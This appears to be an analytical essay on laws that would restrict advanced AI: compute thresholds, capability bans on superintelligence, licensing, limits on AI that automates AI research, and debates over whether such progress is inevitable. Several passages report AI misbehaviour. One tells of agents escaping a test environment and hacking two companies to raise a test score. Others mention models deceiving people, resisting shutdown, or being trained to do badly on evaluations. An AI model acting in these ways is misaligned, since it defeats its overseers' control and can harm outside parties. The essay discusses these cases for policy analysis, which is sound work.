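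A fixed cap also weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A system that would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations today, eight times Aguirre's cap, would fit under the cap in three years. To exclude such systems, legislators would have to halve the cap every year, and each cut would extend the restriction to smaller developers and eventually to large narrow models. The computation needed could fall even faster than this. Reproducing GPT-3's performance cost a tenth as much after two years, though part of that saving may have come from cheaper chips, which don't affect a count of operations.

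Legislators can let officials adjust the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and the Senate bill would let officials redefine theirs by rule if Congress approves. Requiring approval protects companies from arbitrary changes, but algorithms could improve again before Congress acts.

Training caps also don't limit the abilities a model gains by computing for longer when it answers. Aguirre's second cap, 10²⁰ operations per second, limits these only at a very large scale. A model that uses a trillion weights for each fragment of text needs about two trillion operations per fragment, so under the cap it could process 50 million fragments per second. No ordinary user would come near that rate. The cap would mainly stop anyone from running an enormous number of connected agents, or one system running vastly faster than human thought.

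An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* sets out a rule for counting computation. Roughly, it includes every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. Separate copies of a model would be counted separately, but agents that exchange messages would be counted together. The computation behind a "teacher" model would also count towards any student model distilled from it, which closes a loophole. But the same rule would cover a small Python-only model if somebody had pruned it from a general model above the cap.

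### Banning systems by what they can do

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most prominent attempt to restrict AI by capability. The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence in the United States.

The definition changed during the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced instead required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system able to plan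 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

The change from matching people to beating them helps companies whose models are about as good as a person, but it doesn't settle which person. A model may write better contracts than most adults but worse ones than a good lawyer, and the early summary does not specify whose performance counts.

The word "superintelligence" gives little guidance, because people use it for different things. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, applies it to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people at everything. President Trump has said he prefers the word to "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In the House of Lords in January,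 the definition was still "the subject of ongoing debate", according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill goes further than its title, because it also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such trait, including inside a company. The bill lists six. Reason quotes or describes two of them, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more:

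| Precursor trait | A system it might catch |
|---|---|
| Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | A coding agent that runs experiments for an AI company |
| Capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers | An agent that tests a bank's defences |
| Capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A narrow model for designing toxins or viruses |
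| Capacity to deceive humans | Read literally, a poker program that bluffs |
| Capacity to modify its own functions | An agent that rewrites its own software |

The third trait is useful because it covers dangerous biological models that are far too small for a compute cap to affect. The fourth shows how hard it is to write such a list. A poker program has to mislead its opponents, but it can't do anything else, and nobody thinks it could lead to superintelligence. A court might exempt the program under the "could lead to" test, but a company that relied on this would be risking prison for its staff.

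A separate part of the bill would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The EU uses the same threshold to require paperwork and testing. Because the American bill would halt development instead, an error in the threshold would harm developers much more.

After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An expert board would advise the department. The bill would also commit the United States to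 seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls.

People who break or evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, explains this as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

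Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti also thought the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

### The British bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a parallel bill, drafted by ControlAI, in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and create powers to monitor and control such work. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that it would also restrict the precursors to superintelligence and lead to negotiations on an international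 agreement. The bill therefore has the same basic structure as the American one, and probably the same difficulty in deciding which existing abilities count as precursors.

As Stan reported, Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law, and Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Its supporters, who include 15 former ministers, want Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. Bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government opposes the ban, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

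### Would the American bill ban today's AI?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is a September press release from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, who wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors. If the press release is right, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

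A supporter could reply that this is intended. Sanders wants to "hit the brakes", and banning a dangerous product already on sale would not be unusual. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Companies can't tell from the word "superintelligence" which products the sponsors want to keep legal.

The criminal penalties make this vagueness worse because they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Developers can't reliably predict what a general model will be able to do before they train it, so a prosecutor might argue that any large training run was reckless. The law could also discourage some of the narrow work its supporters want, since a small biology company might abandon a useful model rather than risk a court deciding that it "could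 lead to" something worse.

Gary Marcus, who called for a boycott of generative AI the same month, also opposes the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports a federal AI agency. But he calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the bill focuses too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on current ones, and that its authors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people.

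Marcus wrote on 3 September, when the definition still included systems that merely match people. The later wording partly addresses the complaint about breadth, though the list of precursors restores most of that breadth. The complaint about measurement still applies, because somebody has to choose the tests, and a model can beat people on one reasonable set and lose to them on another. Marcus worries that this would let authoritarians manipulate the rules.

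Only another act of Congress could lift the ban. If researchers found a reliable way to control such systems, a company that used the method would still be breaking the law until Congress acted. Marcus objects that this removes an incentive to find such a method.

### Licensing stronger combinations

As an alternative, Marcus recommends wording by Aguirre that is based on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could keep building narrowly scoped tools and systems they reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. For anything that combines more intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had adequate alignment, control and oversight.

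Aguirre's wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would require a prosecutor to show that a system had a forbidden trait. Under Aguirre's wording, uncertainty about a powerful system counts against building it, much as uncertainty about a new drug counts against selling it. A company could also earn permission without a new law. For now, the wording would work like a ban on the most capable general agents, since nobody can give the assurance it requires. Marcus thinks the high bar would push companies to do the research needed to meet it.

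"Current frontier" could mean the frontier on the day the law passes or on the day a developer starts work. Under the second reading, a licensed advance would raise the limit for unlicensed developers, because more systems would then count as well below the frontier. A fixed date would prevent this, but officials would have to keep testing new models against old ones.

This wording also appears to exempt narrowly scoped tools on any subject. Like Aguirre's earlier scheme, it would therefore need separate rules for models built only to break into computers or only to design viruses.

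Aguirre would use liability to support these limits. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, so victims could claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. More limited and controllable systems would get a "safe harbour" from that rule.

Suppose a company can sell either a fully autonomous agent or one that asks for approval before each important step, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing €1 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the autonomous agent's expected cost is €10 million a year. If the safe harbour requires victims of the limited agent to prove carelessness, and they succeed in one case out of five, its expected cost is €2 million a year. The company would choose the limited agent unless full autonomy earned it at least €8 million more a year. If asking for approval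 also prevented accidents, the limited agent's expected cost would be even lower.

Liability makes a vague definition less harmful, because a wrong classification costs a company money but doesn't put it out of business. Courts also decide after the harm, when they know much more about what the system could do. A ruling after the harm is too late for the disasters that worry Aguirre most, so liability can only supplement the licences.

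Yoshua Bengio told Canadian legislators that requiring more oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to make specialised ones, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that most applications in business, science and medicine need a system that answers one kind of question, and that developers can turn a general model into a specialised one, which is "much more innocuous".

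The incentive is real but may be small. In the earlier document-sorting example, the narrow model became cheaper than the general one after about 2 million documents. If new duties raised the general model's price by 20 per cent, the break-even point would fall only to about 1.7 million. A large developer can spread compliance costs over millions of customers, so oversight would have to be expensive to change many decisions. Strict liability could have a larger effect, because its cost grows with use.

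Bengio's last point holds only if specialisation removes the model's other abilities, which fine-tuning and simple pruning often fail to do. A law that set lighter rules for specialised models would therefore need to require a test of whether those abilities are gone. Otherwise a company could give a general model a few weeks of medical training and qualify for the lighter rules.

### Limiting AI that does AI research

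A law could leave most general abilities alone and restrict the one that most speeds up progress in the others. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes restricting AI that can do AI research, including machine-learning engineering and chip design.

The reason to draw the line at AI that can automate AI research is recursive self-improvement, since each better system could do the research faster still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after full automation, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Software improvements don't require new factories, so progress could outpace society's ability to adapt. On this view, this ability is the main reason a gradual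 path from controllable to uncontrollable AI becomes a sudden one.

Under the proposal, an international project would have a monopoly on training runs that exceed a threshold of computation and are meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. In one version, companies would need permission for every run above the threshold, and would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. In the other, they could train without permission, but making a system with the forbidden ability would be illegal. Forethought calls the first version more restrictive and the second riskier.

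Only a few companies could afford training runs above a high threshold, so inspectors could watch each company closely. Inspectors could test a model's abilities at intervals during training, or work inside the company. Forethought adds that law-abiding companies could still make large profits from other kinds of AI. It also says the rule doesn't need a perfect definition, just as fraud is illegal even though no statute lists every way to commit it.

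The comparison with fraud works better for the condition about aims than for the one about results. Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, and investigators can look for evidence of that in emails. A company could leave the same kind of evidence that it was trying to automate its researchers' work. But it could also train a model to program very well for ordinary customers and end up with one that does AI research. Programming is one of the most valuable uses of general models, so a strict rule would cost companies more than Forethought suggests.

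The proposal would also have governments spend money to encourage AI that helps people manage the risks of other AI, for instance by forecasting, analysing policy, finding agreements that benefit both sides, or teaching decision-makers quickly. They could offer grants and prizes, build the systems themselves, or promise to pay for a system that reaches a stated standard. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones in this way is called differential development. Forethought hopes for narrow superintelligence in these fields, like the kind that already exists in chess. That seems unlikely for most of them. A good policy adviser has to understand economics, law and how people will react, so the model would probably be general-purpose even if it were called narrow.

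Forethought admits that legislators might miss a dangerous ability, and that others might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. Recent evidence about Anthropic shows that it is also hard to decide when a system has crossed the line.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The next day, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and later suggested a "skinny bill" covering only that. The existing bill uses the phrase once, without defining it, but it does ban a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

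It is unclear whether METR's estimate meets that test. If the old rate of improvement was 1, the new one is 2. AI might account for almost all of the increase, in which case it roughly doubled the rate. If it accounts for just over half, other changes raised the rate to nearly 1.5 and AI raised it from there to 2, a gain of about a third. Both are consistent with "most", and people could reasonably disagree about whether a gain of a third is great. Reason points out that "automate" has no adverb, so automating even a small part of the research might be enough.

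The estimate also describes a company, but the bill bans systems. Anthropic's researchers use several models along with software and computing power, and it may be impossible to determine how much any one model contributed. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may differ. The measurement also came after the models had done the research, so a regulator who waits for such evidence can only punish an acceleration after it has happened.

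Legislators could set a numerical limit, for example by banning any system that lets a fixed group of researchers finish a standard set of AI experiments in half the time. Officials could run that test before a company deployed the model. A numerical limit would be clearer than "greatly accelerate", although companies might train models to do badly on the test.

### GPT-6 Astra under the four definitions

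OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Astra is a good test of the definitions because it is a commercial product near the level that legislators want to ban.

| Definition | Would it restrict Astra? | What the answer depends on |
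|---|---|---|
| Computation | Almost certainly at 10²⁵ operations, uncertain at 10²⁷ | OpenAI's training records |
| Capability | Probably, through the list of precursors | Tests of hacking, deception and AI research |
| Combination of properties | Yes, unless OpenAI can prove that it has adequate control | The authority's standard of proof |
| Automating AI research | Uncertain | How much Astra speeds up research, or what OpenAI trained it to do |

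Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a leading model from 2026 should be well above the EU threshold. Whether Astra counts as superintelligence under the bill's main definition depends on which people it must outperform, but this hardly matters if it has one of the precursor traits, and the sponsors believe today's models have at least two. Aguirre's wording is the simplest to apply, because Astra is general, operates a computer by itself and is at the frontier of software development.

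If OpenAI made a version that could answer questions but not operate a computer, a compute cap would apply to it just as it does to the original, because the training computation would be the same. The new version might still have a trait the bill forbids, such as the ability to help design a weapon. Aguirre's approach would be more lenient if customers couldn't easily turn the model back into an agent. Forethought's rule would depend on whether researchers could still use the model's answers to speed up their work. Of the four, Aguirre's combination of properties gives OpenAI the clearest reason to make the change.

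An advantage of computation is that regulators can check it before a model is trained, when they can't yet test the model's abilities. A workable law would probably use computation to decide which projects to inspect, and tests during and after training to decide which models to restrict. It would also need a way to inspect small models in dangerous fields such as virology, because a computation threshold high enough to exempt ordinary narrow models would also exempt these.

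## Is risky progress inevitable?

Restricting general AI makes sense only if restrictions can change what happens. Many people think restrictions can't, because they regard general AI as inevitable. "Inevitable" can mean four things: that somebody will build general AI eventually, that somebody will build it soon, that it will take a particular form, or that one company's or country's choice makes no difference. The second claim implies the first, but the claims are otherwise independent and support different policies.

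| Claim | What it supports, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build it eventually | Preparing institutions for its arrival | Delaying it, even by decades |
| Somebody will build it soon | Preparations that take months, not years | Making the first versions safer |
| It will take a particular form, such as agents that replace workers | Making that form safer instead of funding alternatives | When it arrives |
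| One actor's choice makes no difference | Agreements among many actors | Whether such agreements can work |

Suppose five companies are working on the same system. The leader would finish in January, and each of the others would finish two months after the one ahead of it. If only the leader stops, the system arrives two months late, in March. If all five agree to stop and the next developer is two years behind the leader, it arrives two years late. Somebody builds the system in either case, but the agreement delays it 12 times as long as the leader stopping alone.

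### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. They expect people to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides.

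Barnett and colleagues' first evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

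Isolated societies also converged. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They also argue that bans fail when a technology has no good substitute. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, British machine designs reached other countries despite an export ban, and US limits on encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

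The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that a single inventor's choice rarely matters much. If Bell had given up, Gray would still have had a telephone. The inventions are weaker evidence about bans, because nobody was trying to stop any of these inventors. The examples also include only inventions that people did make. The computing power for GPT-4 was available because companies had made and bought the chips, and a government could have limited both production and sales.

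The three failed bans were attempts to stop the spread of something that already existed. They suggest that governments would struggle to contain a trained model once someone had copied its weights, but they are much weaker evidence about whether governments could stop a company from training one.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, but argue that they can't give it up altogether. They also say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, which implies that one company can affect when it happens. So they defend the claims that automation will come eventually and in this form, but largely give up the claim that it will come soon and partly give up the claim that one actor's choice makes no difference.

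### Why agents might replace tools

Barnett and colleagues think companies that use AI only to assist their staff will eventually lose to companies that replace their staff with it. Of their claims, this one matters most to anyone who wants to fund alternatives. They use room cleaning as an example. A company could give a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a robot that does the whole job. A better-equipped cleaner still has to be in the room, so output depends on the number of cleaners, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without a cleaner. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to almost every job.

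This is a strong argument about cost. If a person has to approve every step, that person's time limits how much the system can do, however fast the machine is. But laws and liability can change which system is cheaper to run. If a country required every hospital to have a doctor approve prescriptions, its hospitals would no longer gain an advantage over each other by skipping approval, but they would still face competition from countries without that requirement.

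The argument is also more about autonomy than generality. A cleaning robot can work without supervision and still be unable to write a contract. Even if autonomous systems outcompete the alternatives in every industry, they could be many narrow systems if narrow models can do the work. Existing comparisons leave it uncertain whether they can.

Even if full automation is inevitable, that alone is not a reason to hurry. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is desirable because it would bring medical cures and great wealth sooner. But earlier in 2025, Barnett had estimated a roughly one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Someone who accepts that estimate could believe full automation is certain and still want extra time to decide how people will live without wages.

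### A reply from history

Luke Drago answered Mechanize in October 2025 with *Technocalvinism*. The essay compares Mechanize's view to the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. Both companies have products to promote, so each has a commercial interest in its view of history.

The reply starts with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations each made. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built long paved roads but had no carts. Historians often attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts and that the Incas had llamas. Other technologies disappeared after their invention. Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second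 century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

These examples refute the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about technologies with large, immediate advantages. The Aztecs had no neighbours using carts to outcompete them, whereas governments today watch closely what their rivals do with AI. The Spanish also eventually brought carts to Mexico.

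Drago's best example is renewable energy. Mechanize says that energy is easy to steer because it has substitutes, but solar power was not a competitive substitute for coal until governments paid to make it one. Subsidies let manufacturers sell more panels, and the manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply. If the cost falls by a fifth each time total production doubles, then after ten doublings it is about 11 per cent of what it was (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on an earlier decision to pay for one.

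The comparison with renewable energy is a good argument for funding narrow models, but it has two limits. First, solar panels are all much alike, so experience with one helps manufacturers make the next, whereas progress on a protein model may do little for a model of tax law. Second, a subsidy can create a good alternative without stopping anyone from using the original, just as renewable energy hasn't ended the use of coal and oil.

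Drago also says that Mechanize's thesis is unfalsifiable. If a technology is left undeveloped, supporters of the thesis can say that it had no decisive advantage or that its time has not come. This is a fair criticism of "eventually", because a prediction without a deadline can never be proven wrong. But researchers could test the claim that bans fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They could search old military and business records for technologies that experts at the time expected to be decisive, then count how many were built. Relying on judgments made beforehand would stop anyone from changing what counts as decisive to fit the outcome.

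Another objection is that people who believed their own claims that progress is inevitable wouldn't need to recruit engineers. Drago makes the same point about Karl Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. But someone can be sure that an outcome is coming and still want it to come sooner, so the objection works only against the claim that one company's efforts make no difference.

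Individual choices have affected AI's timing. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can verify this, but the examples suggest that different choices might have delayed general AI. Slowing AI is harder now that it earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

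Two of the reply's other arguments are weaker now. The first was that very few people can advance the best models, so talented researchers could redirect the field by working on something else. Their choice has less influence now that AI does a growing share of the research. The second was that tools which assist people were more useful than the "stumbling agents" of 2025 and would improve faster because they had more customers. Agents now handle day-long software tasks, so supporters of assistive tools can no longer rely on agents being bad at the work, though such tools may still win some markets.

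### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Even if people can't prevent a dangerous technology, they may be able to develop protection against it first through differential development, which Forethought also recommends. As Drago says, "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", so defenders can start work before anyone has built the weapon.

Suppose a system that can break into most hospital networks will arrive in 2030, and software that can block it will arrive in 2033. Hospitals will be exposed for three years. If a government pays to bring the defensive software forward to 2029, that exposure disappears, even though the attacking system still arrives in 2030. The policy therefore works even if both technologies are inevitable, unless their order is fixed too.

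Putting defence first depends partly on being able to develop the defence without the attack. This is fairly easy for physical defences such as better ventilation, which reduces the spread of any airborne disease. It is harder for software, because tools that find flaws help attackers too, and research on a defensive model may reveal how to make an offensive one. Funders have to predict whether the work will help defenders more than attackers.

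Drago proposes speeding up three technologies: models that belong to individual users and act for them, decentralised AI that small groups can run on their own computers, and powerful narrow models, or "AlphaFold for everything". Together they make sense as a plan for spreading economic power, but decentralised AI makes misuse harder to prevent, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous once many small groups are running it. Someone who supports narrow models for safety reasons could therefore accept Drago's proposal for narrow models and reject the one for decentralised AI.

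### Technologies that people abandoned

People have given up or put off many technologies that once looked promising. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned nuclear weapons 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

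Feasible technologies have stalled for many reasons. Some governments worried about the risks or had signed a treaty. Others ran out of money, or their officials quarrelled. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. That misunderstanding is no guide to policy, and some of the proposed causes in other cases are doubtful. Verfassungsblog attributes the early decline of electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries may explain it just as well.

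Nuclear weapons are evidence both for and against the claim that risky progress is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues emphasise that many countries built them, while Maas emphasises that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they had started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so 71 to 76 per cent of those programmes did not lead to a present-day arsenal. Some countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them.

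The value of partial success depends on the danger. Every country that gives up nuclear weapons removes some risk of war or theft. But if a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping three quarters of the projects would not be nearly enough. It would still help if the remaining developers were fewer, slower and easier to inspect.

Human cloning is the best example of restraint without an obvious substitute, and Barnett and colleagues call it an apparently genuine counterexample. But they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They are right about the advantage, since a company can sell a better AI model within weeks, while a government that cloned talented people would have to wait for them to grow up.

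A restriction that lasts a generation can succeed even if it later ends, because many supporters of limits on AI want a few years or decades in which to make it safe. Cloning shows that people can hold back for that long, but the profits from cloning are small, so it doesn't show whether they can do the same when the profits are large.

It is hard to tell how common restraint is, because abandoned technologies leave few records. Hardly anyone remembers a weapon that never got past a committee. Historians may also assume that a project ended because it couldn't work, when its backers stopped because of the danger. Both problems make restraint look rarer than it was. Counting projects that people dropped only because they were useless or too expensive would make it look more common. Maas described a longer list, which then had about 160 candidate cases, and said many of them needed much more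 analysis.

Even a perfect list of technologies abandoned because of their dangers wouldn't show how often people abandon dangerous technologies, because nobody knows how many they considered. If they gave up 40, the rate would be 20 per cent of 200 but only 2 per cent of 2,000. The rate among technologies that promised quick profits or military power would be more useful, and few of the clear cases of restraint belong in that group.

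Maas doesn't claim that the historical record makes restraint on AI likely. Past projects were easier to stop when they took a long time, earned nothing along the way, belonged to one institution or disgusted the public. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies in at least two countries are developing it.

### Two readings of the same history

Disagreements about inevitability are hard to settle because they depend on how people read history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines a related dispute, over whether AGI will transform society, and identifies three underlying questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. The paper argues that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proved.

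The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about how technology grows. Kurzweil thinks that technology as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The two curves are almost identical at first. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit a quantity has reached. A quantity at 1 per cent of its limit grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, and one at 10 per cent grows at 90 per cent of that rate. The difference becomes obvious only near the middle of the curve, where the growth rate has halved. Somebody who doesn't know the limit can't tell from early data which curve applies.

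Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet. Internet use must level off somewhere, but Modis's estimate of the limit was too low.

Barnett et al. and Drago disagree partly because they consider different timescales. Spain and Mexico developed many of the same things over 10,000 years, but the Aztecs could go without carts for any one century before 1519. A legislature deciding on a ten-year limit needs to know what happens over decades, and it can learn little about that from evidence spanning millennia.

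Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help to make it so. A company that thinks its rivals will build AGI regardless has a reason to race, and its racing convinces the others that AGI is coming. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites a similar observation by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. This explains the race between companies well, but convincing one company that AGI is not inevitable would not be enough to stop it racing, because it also has to believe that the others will slow down.

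Technological determinism also appears outside industry. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds forms of it in the investor Marc Andreessen's optimism about markets, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings of doom, and even in the work of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, although DAIR explicitly rejects such thinking. DAIR expects technology to reinforce existing injustices unless people deliberately organise against it. This is a prediction of what will happen by default, so it leaves room for policy.

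### Whether companies can slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents, though both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models. A company can therefore pause briefly on its own, but it is much less certain that it can do so for long.

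A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement says competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They were not yet asking for a slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder reports that the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagree among themselves.

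A simple game shows why promises to slow down may need enforcement tools behind them. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and gain 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Now suppose inspectors impose a penalty of 2 for racing. A company that races alone gains only 2, and one that races against another racer loses 1. Slowing down is now the better choice in both cases, but only if the inspectors can reliably detect who is racing.

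In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a way to provide such checks. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

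Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

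Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors did not seem to punish a short delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down a little. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more model generations would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the danger point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end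 of the year or two Amodei wants. Even these totals are probably too high, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

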